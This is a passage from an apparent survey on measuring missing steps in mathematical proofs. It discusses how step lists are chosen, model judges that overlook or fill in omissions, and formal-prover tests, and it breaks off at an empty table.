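Logical equivalence is too loose a test of whether two formal statements mean the same thing. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and this holds for any two theorems, however unrelated. All six steps of the n³ − n proof are true statements about integers, so a program that checked only for provable equivalence could match any of them with any other. *SemantEq* (2026) instead requires that each statement can be turned into the other through a chain of permitted changes,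 such as rearranging it or renaming its variables, and "bridges" from a library of mathematics. Choosing the bridges still requires mathematical judgement about which statements mean the same thing.

Comparing texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent meaning, is a poor substitute. On the hardest part of the benchmark that Habibullah and colleagues studied, each problem comes with a heavily reworded copy and with versions in which a small change makes it a different problem. Existing models almost never rank the true copy first, because the altered versions share more of the original wording. "6 divides n³ + n" closely resembles the theorem in the worked example but is false for n = 1.

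### Cutting the same proof into different steps

Even an error-free judge would give different omission rates for different lists of gold steps. In the six-step proof that 6 divides n³ − n, an annotator could reasonably combine the three middle steps into the single step "the product is divisible by 2 and by 3, which are coprime". Candidate B, the one-sentence proof, omits all three, so combining them would lower its rate from 3/6 (50%) to 1/4 (25%).

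Other divisions move the rate in the opposite direction. An annotator might combine the factorisation with the remark that the factors are consecutive, or split the factorisation into two steps, first taking out n to get n(n² − 1) and then factoring n² − 1.

| List of gold steps | A: full proof | B: one sentence | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six steps | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 combined | 0% | 25% | 75% |
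| Steps 1 and 2 combined | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Step 1 split in two | 14% | 57% | 86% |

In the last row, even candidate A omits a step because it states the factorisation without showing n(n² − 1). Defining an atomic step as the smallest self-contained claim or transformation arguably favours this list. *DAG-Math* favours it more clearly because its definition allows only a single algebraic operation, substitution or application of a named lemma. A strict definition makes lists more consistent, but it adds routine steps that a good proof may leave out.

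Step size can also reverse a ranking. A candidate could leave out the factorisation but say that n³ − n has an even factor and a factor divisible by 3, that 2 and 3 are coprime, and that 6 therefore divides n³ − n. On the original list it omits two of six steps (33%) and does better than B, which omits 50%. With the three middle steps combined, it omits two of four (50%) and does worse than B, which omits 25%. Each list implicitly assigns weights to the parts of a proof, and combining three steps into one cuts their total weight to a third of what it was relative to the other steps.

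Larger steps can also increase the effect of wording. Suppose a combined step counts as present only when the judge finds all three of its claims. If the judge overlooks each claim 10% of the time and the errors are independent, it will wrongly mark the step absent 27% of the time.

The same difficulty arises when researchers check the factual accuracy of long texts. FActScore, a common measure of this accuracy, splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compares several ways of splitting and finds that the score depends on the method. One method produced claims that covered the text well and stayed faithful to it, but it rated worst because many claims could have been split further. A higher FActScore didn't always come from a better list of claims. An evaluator therefore has to inspect the lists of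 gold steps themselves rather than choose among them by the omission rates they produce.

Two checks from this research transfer easily to proofs. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends removing any claim the original text does not support. Any step that a judge has added to the gold solution should likewise be removed, since candidates would otherwise lose credit for omitting something the reference never contained. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a model to estimate whether the separate claims together support the whole original. Applied to a gold solution, this would catch step lists that leave out part of the argument. Candidates could otherwise omit that part without losing credit.

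### One list per problem

FActScore needs a new list of facts for every text it evaluates. The omission rate uses a list of steps made from the reference proof, so the same list can be used for every candidate solution to a problem. Li and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues both work this way. Azmi and colleagues prompt the judge to count the numbered gold steps and then return a verdict for each one, so merging two steps or skipping one would leave a visible gap in the output.

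In the central study, the judge makes a new list of steps for each candidate, so it could use the original six steps for n³ − n in one call and combine the middle three in another. The same one-sentence proof would then score 50% the first time and 25% the second. Random variation like this would largely average out over hundreds of problems, but a systematic difference would not. Such a difference could arise because the judge sees the candidate while it splits the reference. For example, it might list small steps separately where the candidate spells them out and combine them where the candidate is brief. The length of the list would then depend on the solution's style, which may differ between base and tool runs.

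A fixed list removes this source of error but still reflects one choice of step size. Researchers could prepare a coarse and a fine list for each problem, grade every candidate against both and report the two rates. If tool runs omitted more steps on both lists, step size would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The candidate's own step size should matter less. The judging prompt in *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, counts a reference step as matched even if the response merges it with another step or splits it into several. This instruction avoids penalizing different formatting, but it doesn't cover responses that contain only part of a reference step.

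### Steps that are partly present

A third verdict, "partial", handles such cases. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki uses it to assess eleven attempts by a language model at a problem he contributed to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The official solution has seven broad steps, such as finding a key numerical invariant and using a symmetry to simplify the final calculation. An attempt earns one point for each step fully discovered and half a point for each step partly discovered.

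In the fourth attempt, the model fully discovered two steps, partly discovered four and missed one. Its omission rate depends heavily on how the partial steps count:

- If they count as present, the rate is 1/7, or 14%.
- If each counts as half, the rate is 3/7, or 43%.
- If they count as absent, the rate is 5/7, or 71%.

The printed score for this attempt is 3 points, but the verdicts in the step table add up to 4. Using the printed score would give a rate of 57%.

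Giving half a point for a partial verdict is a convention, and it treats a solution that lacks one detail of a step the same as one that has barely begun it. The range from 14% to 71% is more informative than the middle figure alone. Its width also suggests that the steps are too broad for a simple count. Splitting them would turn many partial verdicts into clear ones, but it would also make the list longer and give the judge more opportunities to make mistakes. Partial verdicts should be rare when steps are atomic, so a large number of them would suggest that the list needs more work.

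### Averaging over problems or steps

The last choice is how to combine problems with different numbers of steps. An evaluator can compute a rate for each problem and average the rates, which weights every problem equally. Or they can divide the total number of missing steps by the total number of gold steps, which gives a problem with sixteen steps four times the weight of one with four. Bayat and colleagues don't state which they did.

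The choice can decide which run looks better. Suppose that a model solves the same two problems with and without an interpreter:

| | Missing from a 4-step solution | Missing from a 16-step solution | Average of the two rates | All steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 (25%) | 8 (50%) | 37.5% | 45% |
| Tool run | 3 (75%) | 4 (25%) | 50% | 35% |

The tool run has a higher omission rate by the first method and a lower one by the second. Averaging over problems shows how complete a typical solution is and keeps a few long references from dominating the result. But in a four-step solution, one mistaken verdict changes that solution's rate by 25 percentage points. Pooling all the steps reduces the influence of such mistakes but makes the result more sensitive to step size, because an annotator who splits a proof more finely gives that problem more weight.

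## Whether model judges notice an absent step

A judge that doesn't recognise a reworded step makes a solution look less complete than it is. Judges can also overlook a step that is absent. If a model could reliably tell from the solution alone that steps were missing, researchers might not need the omission rate, because they could ask the model without first splitting a gold solution. Most of the evidence suggests that models are poor at this, although few tests isolate the skill cleanly.

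### Scoring solutions after deleting steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran the most direct test in mathematics. They took 450 solutions, with a median of 13 steps, from a public collection of model-written solutions to competition problems. Human annotators had labelled every step in the collection, and had marked all the steps in these 450 as correct and useful. Mittal and Arike then randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, between about 30% and 90% of the way through, which gave 1,800 shortened solutions with known omissions.

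Three judges, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, read each problem with a shortened solution and rated the solution's coverage from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means all the reasoning is present, 3 that most of it is, and 2 that several important steps are missing. The scale comes from work by Emmons and colleagues on whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One example in the instructions asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A solution that only computes the square root of 25 gets 2, and one that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem gets 3.

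Mittal and Arike also needed to know what score each shortened solution deserved. They took these reference scores from GPT-4.1, not from people, and gave GPT-4.1 the original solution and the list of deleted steps along with the shortened solution.

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
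| 50% | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 | 2.17 |

All three judges scored above the reference at every deletion level, and their averages stayed near 3 even at the heaviest. They did lower their scores when steps were missing. Between the lightest and heaviest deletions, the averages of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell about two thirds as far as the reference did, and DeepSeek's fell about half as far.

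A score of 3 is also more reasonable than "70% deleted" suggests. Only the middle steps could be deleted, so a 13-step solution loses six steps at this level and keeps seven, including its beginning and end. Most of the steps are still present, but only barely, and the description of a 2 seems to fit such a solution better.

The judges' rankings agreed only weakly with the reference. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. For DeepSeek it was statistically indistinguishable from zero except at the heaviest deletion level, where it was 0.15. The correlations were low partly because Mittal and Arike calculated each one within a single deletion level, where every solution had lost a similar share of its steps. The judges therefore had to tell which deletions mattered more, which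 is harder than telling a light deletion from a heavy one. DeepSeek also gave the top score to 95% of the solutions at the lightest level, which left little variation to compare with the reference.

Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the judges being too lenient and how much from the reference being too strict. GPT-4.1 might mark a solution down because it is given a list of deletions, even when a reader could easily supply the deleted steps. Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task, and they say a better prompt or a finer scale might help.

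The same judges were much better at noticing a step that was present but wrong. In another experiment, Mittal and Arike had a model rewrite one step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. When asked about that step alone, the judges rejected 83% to 95% of the rewritten steps and 10% to 30% of the original ones. The two tasks use different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a stated error is easier to notice than an omission because it gives the judge something to examine.

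### Asking only whether the answer follows

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gave four open models, with up to 26 billion parameters, worked solutions to grade-school word problems and asked whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required computational step, and others contained an invented supporting fact. The table gives the share that each model rejected.

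| Judge | Intact (%) | Step deleted (%) | Fact invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5-3B's result shows very little about omissions, because it answered "VALID" to nearly everything. Gemma-4-26B's result is more informative, because it rejected six times as many solutions with an invented fact as with a deleted step, so a general tendency to approve solutions does not explain its leniency towards omissions.

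Madiraju points out that passing these solutions can be defensible, because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three boxes of four pens at $2 a pen. If someone deletes the line "3 × 4 = 12 pens", the remaining line, "12 × $2 = $24", still gives the right answer, and it is obvious where the 12 comes from, so a judge that passes the solution has made no mistake. Madiraju suggests adding solutions with known errors and telling the judges to check that every step is there. Without those controls, the test can't distinguish a judge that overlooked the omission from one that noticed it and considered it acceptable.

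### Judges that supply the missing step themselves

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem in formal logic, where a program can settle whether a step follows. The proof had to combine two facts, "Operational" and "Dispensers", with Rule 5, which states that together they imply a third, "Controlled". The model QwQ-32B cited both facts and drew the conclusion but left out Rule 5. A theorem prover rejected the step because the two facts alone imply nothing about the third, but the language-model judges accepted it. Rule 5 was among the problem's premises, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the judges filled it in from the context or from their own expectations.

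A judge computing an omission rate could make the same mistake. If the candidate omits Rule 5, the judge might still mark it as present (a false presence) because the conclusion makes sense only with that rule.

The researchers also found the opposite error: the same kind of judge that can accept a real omission can also reject a valid inference that is only compressed. Another proof established that something was either a research team or a medicinal plant, and that it would not be infected in either case. It then concluded in a single step that there was no infection. The theorem prover confirmed that this step was valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when judging without the prover.

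Even with reference proofs, three language-model judges agreed with human annotators on the validity of only 71% to 84% of the proofs. Agreement rose to 95% when a model only translated each step into logical notation and a theorem prover decided whether the step followed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the judges' mistakes came from filling gaps in the proofs, and they used the references to assess validity, not to look for particular steps. A theorem prover is much harder to apply to an olympiad proof, where translating the argument is most of the work.

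### Lenient grading of university proofs

On harder mathematics, model judges pass many proofs that experts reject. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts, matched to the problems by field, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven models graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows only small flaws in exposition.

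The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs they failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but only because it also failed 12.3% of the proofs they had passed, which partly offset those it wrongly passed.

These figures include more than overlooked omissions, because the experts also failed proofs for false premises, circular reasoning and irrelevant arguments. Some of the proofs did omit something essential. In one graph theory problem, the solver assumed a one-to-one correspondence that needed to be verified, and never addressed the requirement that the graph be connected.

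Stricter instructions barely changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched those of experts. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model two kinds of rubric, one that lets a proof leave steps implicit if a specialist would find them trivial, and one that penalises the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second. The experts had graded only by the first, so the correlation should have fallen more if the model had really applied the stricter standard. GPT-5.2 Pro apparently applied much the same standard under both.

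Leniency also varied by field and by judge. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 above the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard contour integrals, while some model judges require these steps to be written out. Applying the same leniency correction to every grade would therefore make some grades less accurate.

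### A judge that looks only for gaps

So far the judges have mostly been asked a broad question, but a narrower one may work better. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) divided the grading of olympiad-level inequality problems among five judges. One checks the final answer, and the others each look for one kind of fault, such as generalising from a few numerical examples. The Logical Gap Judge looks for missing transitions, unjustified claims and vague derivations.

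This judge agreed with human labels on 96% of 80 solutions, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 98%. These figures imply that about half the solutions had a gap, so the judge could not have scored this well by always giving the same verdict. A single judge that assessed the answer and every kind of fault at once agreed poorly with the human labels on the same solutions.

This is the best result for a judge without a step list, and it counts against the idea that models cannot detect missing steps. However, 96% agreement on 80 solutions means three disagreements, and the true rate could plausibly be below 90%. Sheng and colleagues also picked the model behind each judge partly for its performance, so agreement might be lower on new solutions. Finally, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict for the whole solution. That verdict could be correct even if the judge detected only one of five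 gaps, but measuring an omission rate requires detecting all five.

Many of the gaps may have been easy to spot. Sheng and colleagues ran the judge on solutions to their test problems from a range of models, and on average 85% of the solutions failed. Some asserted that a bound was the best possible without deriving it. Stronger models may leave gaps that are harder to spot.

Narrow questions haven't worked as well elsewhere. Ren and colleagues had judges look specifically for shortcuts, but the judges missed many of the cases that experts identified. The rate of reported shortcuts also varied widely by model. On the same 300 solutions, it was 25.8% for a Claude judge, 26.4% for a Gemini judge and 46.4% for GPT-5.2, which tended to report more shortcuts when given rules that tightened the definition.

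Ren and colleagues also tried an ordinary step checker, which looks for errors in individual steps and ignores the solution's strategy. It found nothing wrong in 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts. For example, a solution that finds the root of an equation by repeatedly halving an interval may contain no false step, even if the problem was meant to test an analytical argument. The checker also reported local slips in 53.0% of the sound solutions.

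### The reward model after steps are removed

The central study includes a deletion test, but Bayat and colleagues used it to check whether their process reward model gave a stable comparison between base and tool runs. They took problems for which the model had rated both solutions correct, randomly removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps from each solution, and had the model rate them again. Its verdicts on the shortened base and tool solutions agreed 89% of the time with 5% of steps removed, 86% with 10% and 81% with 20%. Bayat and colleagues conclude that the comparison is reasonably stable.

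The verdicts could also agree because the reward model hardly reacts to missing steps and keeps rating both solutions correct. If every solution has the same chance of a changed verdict, and changes in the two runs are independent, the chance that the verdicts differ is 2f(1 − f), where f is the share of verdicts that change. After the heaviest removal, the verdicts differed 19% of the time, which gives an f of about 11%. On this reading, the reward model still rated almost nine in ten solutions correct with a fifth of their steps missing.

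But the equation has a second answer, with f at about 89%. If the reward model had rejected most of the shortened solutions, its verdicts would have agreed just as often, because it would usually have rejected both solutions. The published agreement rates are consistent with either case. The paper does not report the share of shortened solutions that the model still rated correct, which would show which case is right.

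Low sensitivity to deleted steps seems more likely, since the reward model scores only the steps that a solution states. Such a model could still be useful for comparing the correctness of those steps, but its score could not confirm that steps are missing. That would weaken the part of the central study's case that treats a lower reward score and a higher omission rate as converging evidence of the same failure.

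### How much a step list helps

A step list replaces an open search for missing steps with a series of checks for specific ones. Given the one-sentence proof that 6 divides n³ − n, a judge without a list has to decide whether anything is missing, and it may find nothing because the proof is already familiar. A judge with the list can check whether the sentence mentions that one of the factors is even. It doesn't, and the judge can determine this without forming an opinion of the proof.

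Matching is also prone to error. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The best average F1 score was 71%. On changes to computer code, no model exceeded 40%. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and they scored at least 86% on code and almost 100% on poetry. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the deletion task by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism in these models has trouble with gaps because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to.

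The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, the texts were longer than most proofs, and an answer counted only if it reproduced the missing line exactly. But the setup resembles that of the central study, where GPT-5 reads the gold solution alongside the candidate and returns only the missing steps. A model given two texts side by side may not compare them item by item.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much an item-by-item comparison helps judges of medical notes. They made flawed copies of consultation notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then had eight designs of judge score the flawed and intact versions. The judges scored the flawed version lower for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where random guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically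 and taking votes among several judgments did not make the judges useful for finding omissions in single notes.

Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking each one against the note did help. A pipeline built this way detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that instructed a model to follow the same procedure detected 36.9%, so it still missed most of the flawed notes, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to requiring a definite verdict on each fact.

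If this carries over to mathematics, the form of the judge's answer matters at least as much as the gold solution. The prompts in Li et al. and Azmi et al. require a verdict on each step. This is closer to the procedure that worked on medical notes than the central study's approach, in which the judge lists the absent steps.

Fox and colleagues' result may not carry over well to mathematics. Proofs do have the advantage that people can check a list of gold steps in advance, whereas Fox and colleagues needed a model to extract the facts from a transcript, and it could miss some. But a judge can often deduce a missing step from the rest of a proof, which it can't do for a patient's allergy missing from a note, so it may be more likely to credit steps the candidate never wrote.

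No published study appears to have measured how much a step list improves the detection of missing steps in mathematics. *C2-Faith* provides indirect evidence, since GPT-4.1 scored the same solutions 0.35 to 0.95 points lower when it was given the original solution and the deleted steps. But because it was told what was missing, this difference is closer to an upper limit on a list's benefit than to a measurement of it. Ma and colleagues found that a reference and marking scheme made o3's overall grades more accurate, but this doesn't show that o3 detected omissions better. Hasan and colleagues checked verdicts on individual steps, but only for judging with a list, so there is no result without a list for comparison.

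There is even less evidence on the strongest models. The most capable judges in the mathematical tests, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, graded whole proofs or looked for shortcuts, while the tests with deleted steps used older or much smaller models. Frontier models from later in 2026 may be considerably better at noticing omissions. They may also be better at filling in the missing steps themselves, which would lead them to mark more absent steps as present.

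The missing experiment would take little work, because the 1,800 shortened solutions from *C2-Faith* already come with a record of every deleted step. A current model could judge each solution three times: alone, beside the original solution, and against a fixed list of steps with a verdict required on each. The test would also need reworded but complete solutions, so that a judge could not do well just by reporting more steps as missing.

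## How to tell a terse argument from a gap

When a judge correctly reports that a step is absent from a candidate, the solver may have left an easy inference to the reader or may never have had an argument at that point. Much of the disagreement between the three views is about which explanation is usually right. The omission rate can't distinguish them, because the text is the same in both cases.

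A reader can determine from the text whether the stated argument supports the inference. If the conclusion follows from the stated claims with only routine additions, the reader can rely on the proof, regardless of what the solver had worked out. Otherwise, the proof has a gap, even if the solver knew how to fill it.

### Signs of a gap

Wording is a poor guide to whether an argument is terse or has a gap. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs a model to look for non-trivial results introduced with "it is clear that", appeals to induction that don't carry it out, and claims that an argument "extends". Mathematicians use the same phrases for routine steps, and a solver can leave a gap without using any of them. The prompt therefore also has the model judge whether each step would need more justification in a competition.

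Some gaps can't be fixed by adding a sentence. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at one point and then treated them as identical polynomials. Human annotators correctly objected that the coefficients need not match. For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. This is a different kind of fault because the missing case might be easy, hard or false, and the reader can't tell which without working it out.

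*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that writes, checks and revises olympiad proofs. Its checker separates critical errors from justification gaps. It doesn't check steps that rely on a critical error, but when it finds a justification gap, it assumes the claim is true and checks the rest of the proof. It can therefore distinguish a proof with one unexplained step from a proof that would fail anyway. Huang and Yang found that the checker sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps, and they concede that a minor gap may simply be a concise argument.

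### Proving one step at a time

A formal prover, which writes proofs for a computer to check, offers a stricter test of whether a step follows. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) turns the steps of textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 separate formal statements, about nine per exercise. Each statement has the form Γ ⊢ g, where Γ is the list of facts available at that point and g is the claim to prove from them. For example, one solution differentiates both sides of f(x) = f(−x), which holds because f is even. The prover gets this equation and the fact that f is differentiable, and must show that f′(x) = −f′(−x).

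When testing a step, the prover can use any claim the solution has already stated, even one it failed to prove, so one difficult step doesn't prevent the others from being tested. Xie and colleagues call each statement a "proof gap", but these are not gaps in the sense used here, since the textbook's arguments are sound and Lean has checked a proof of every statement.

Three small specialised provers got eight attempts at each step and eight at each whole exercise. The last two columns show the share of steps proved, averaged over exercises.

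| Prover | Steps proved (%) | Whole exercises proved (%) | Steps proved where the prover also proved the exercise (%) | Steps proved where it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 35.4 | 4.3 | 75.1 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 33.3 | 3.3 | 75.9 | 27.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 32.0 | 2.9 | 79.1 | 26.1 |

The last two columns, which Xie and colleagues call coverage, give the share of textbook steps that a prover could prove. This differs from the step coverage of a written solution, which is the share of those steps that appear in it.

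The provers failed to prove 21% to 25% of the textbook's steps even on exercises they solved. Some of these failures may be bad luck within eight attempts. Others probably occurred because the prover's own proof avoided the step, which supports the view that a valid proof need not contain every gold step. On exercises they failed to solve, the provers could still prove more than a quarter of the steps, so many sound steps don't guarantee a proof.

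An evaluator who tested a model's solution this way would need stronger evidence of a gap than a failed proof, such as a counterexample to the step. Every step in this benchmark is provable, so each failure reflects a limit of the prover. General-purpose models do much better than the specialised provers, but the two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each proved only 87.9% of a sample of 280 steps. With either model, an evaluator who treated every failure as a gap would have wrongly rejected about one sound step in eight.

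Standard automation also cannot define which steps are routine. The automatic proof methods that Xie and colleagues tried in Lean together proved only 11.2% of the steps. By that standard, a textbook solution would have to include almost nine in ten of its steps, which is much stricter than a human reader would be.

The benchmark also starts from sound solutions, and Xie and colleagues say that it does not test whether a prover can detect an invalid step. Applying the method to a model's solution would require a faithful translation, because a translator that quietly corrected a mistake would hide it from the evaluator.

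In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a similar method without a formal language. A model rewrites a proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks whether each argument establishes its conclusion from those premises. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma cited this result as if it showed that all the nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. Placing the premise beside its use exposes this error, which is easy to miss in a long proof.

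They tested the method on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors, while a model that read each proof as a whole found 54%. For both, about three quarters of the reported errors were genuine. The difference is only about three errors, so the result is encouraging but not firm. The method also lets the user set the standard of rigour by asking a final model to ignore minor objections.

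### Restoring a hidden step

Another way to test whether readers could supply a step is to remove it from a complete proof and ask them to restore it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mask-Proof* with 292 formulas from proofs in recent research papers. They hid one formula at a time, added any definitions from elsewhere in the paper that the proof relied on, and asked 17 models to fill in the blank. A language model then judged whether each answer was equivalent to the hidden formula. Its verdicts matched experts' verdicts on 96.8% of 1,273 answers.

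GPT-5.2 restored 63.3% of the hidden formulas, the most of any model, and Qwen3-14B restored 8.1%, the fewest. These formulas were hard to restore because an AI agent had picked steps that required real inference. When the researchers hid formulas at random instead, Qwen3-14B's score rose to 50.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 29.0% to 74.4%. Even a weak model could restore about half of the randomly chosen formulas, which suggests that a proof could often omit a formula without leaving a gap.

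The kind of step omitted also matters. In 30 proofs, Zhang, Tan and colleagues hid every possible formula and recorded how often models could restore it by a shortcut. The models could restore 90.0% of bookkeeping steps and 77.9% of algebraic manipulations this way, but only 52.9% of steps that applied a lemma or theorem. A missing application of a theorem therefore deserves more suspicion than a missing line of algebra, although algebra in a hard proof can also be difficult.

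A model may restore a formula without justifying it, by guessing from the pattern of the surrounding lines or working backwards from what comes next. To test for working backwards, the researchers deleted most of the text after the blank. The scores of two small models fell only slightly, from 24.4% to 20.8% and from 23.8% to 23.1%. A restored formula can also look right but be wrong. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reproduced a pair of 3 × 3 matrices with two signs reversed, so that they represented f(x, −y) instead of f(x, y).

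These tests show the model where the missing formula belongs, but a terse solution doesn't mark its omissions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, to locate missing steps as well as write them. The paper defines a *thought leap* as a pair of neighbouring steps with too little explanation between them. To create examples, the researchers deleted one to three steps from model-written solutions, leaving about a fifth of the solutions intact. On 10,000 held-out solutions, 78.0% of the leaps CoT-Bridge reported were real deletions, and it found 78.4% of all the deletions. A model ten times the size without this training scored about 34% on both measures.

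They then used CoT-Bridge to fill in leaps in two large collections of worked solutions and trained other models on the results. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the expanded version of NuminaMath, one of the two collections, compared with 43.9% after training on the original. The gains were 1.4 to 3.4 points in the other three combinations of model and collection. In one of those three, the average rose by 3.4 points when CoT-Bridge chose where to add steps, but by only 0.6 when steps were added at random places.

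These gains show that small models learn better from fuller solutions, as students often do, but not that the original solutions had gaps. CoT-Bridge was trained on solutions with steps deleted, and every deleted step counted as a leap, even if any reader could supply it. It made about 1.6 million insertions in NuminaMath's 859,000 solutions, and 43% of the insertions came at the start of a solution, where they typically set out the approach. A proof is valid without a stated plan. CoT-Bridge could therefore help to locate omissions, but deciding which of them are gaps would require something else.

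### Proving a theorem in a given way

A proof checker can accept a proof that has nothing in common with the one the evaluator meant to test. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, studied this problem in Euclid's *Elements*. Proposition 6 of Book I says that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction. If side AB were longer than side AC, one could mark a point D on AB so that DB equals AC. Triangle DBC would then be congruent to triangle ABC, which is impossible because DBC is only part of ABC. A shorter proof lays the triangle on its own mirror image, which shows that the two sides match. Lean accepts either proof, because it checks only that a proof establishes the stated theorem.

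Mao and colleagues' system, Pistis, turns each of Euclid's sentences into a formal step, keeps the steps in order, and makes each proposition Euclid cites available where he cites it. Fourteen reviewers rated how closely formal proofs of 30 propositions followed Euclid's argument, on a scale from 0 to 5. Pistis's proofs averaged 4.52, and those in an earlier collection, LeanEuclid, averaged 3.68. Both collections cover the same theorems, so the ratings measure only how closely the proofs follow Euclid's route. The omission rate measures much the same thing for a valid informal solution, and the mirror-image proof would score poorly on both measures.

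Following the text sentence by sentence also exposes gaps in the text itself. Whenever Euclid relied on an earlier fact, Pistis tried six automatic methods of proving it from what he had already established. All six failed for 33 of 311 such facts. Mao and colleagues recorded these as gaps and found 17 other gaps and two wrong citations in the translation. In Proposition 35 of Book III, for instance, Euclid considers two chords that cross inside a circle. He covers the cases where both pass through the centre and where neither does, but not the case where only one does. Mao and colleagues added the missing case, and the proposition holds.

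They distinguish such gaps from *refutations*, in which a formal proof shows that a step is false or a counterexample shows that it doesn't follow. They refuted an AI-written proof of another proposition because it claimed a certain angle was a right angle. A refutation is a matter of fact, but they say that deciding how large an omission must be to count as a gap is inherently subjective.

### A procedure for classifying missing steps

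These tests can be combined into a procedure for sorting the steps that a judge reports as missing. The procedure below is a synthesis of them, and no published study appears to have tried it. For each missing gold step, an evaluator asks:

1. Does the candidate's own route need the step? If not, its absence is no fault.
2. If the route needs it, does the step follow easily from what the candidate states? If it does, the candidate is terse at that point. If not, it has a gap.
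3. Does the argument hold once the evaluator has supplied the easy steps? If not, the candidate has a gap or an error somewhere else.

Candidate B, the one-sentence proof that 6 divides n³ − n, omits steps 3, 4 and 5, which give one reason why a product of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 6. These steps follow easily from the word "consecutive", and the argument holds once a reader supplies them, so B is a terse proof. The reader could also reason that, for positive n, dividing the product by 6 gives the number of ways to choose three objects from n + 1, which must be a whole number. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the candidate's inference has an easy justification, even if it differs from the one in the gold solution.

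Candidate C omits steps 1 to 5 but is still valid, because it checks the six possible remainders instead and needs none of those steps. This approach relies on the claim that the remainder of n³ − n depends only on the remainder of n. C states the claim, which is easy to confirm, since adding 6 to n changes n³ − n by a multiple of 6.

Candidate D, the computer check up to 10,000, also lacks the five steps and doesn't need them, because it works by checking cases, as C does. It fails only when the evaluator asks whether the argument holds, because 10,000 cases do not cover every integer.

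| Candidate | Absent gold steps | Does the route need them? | Do they follow easily? | Does the argument hold? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
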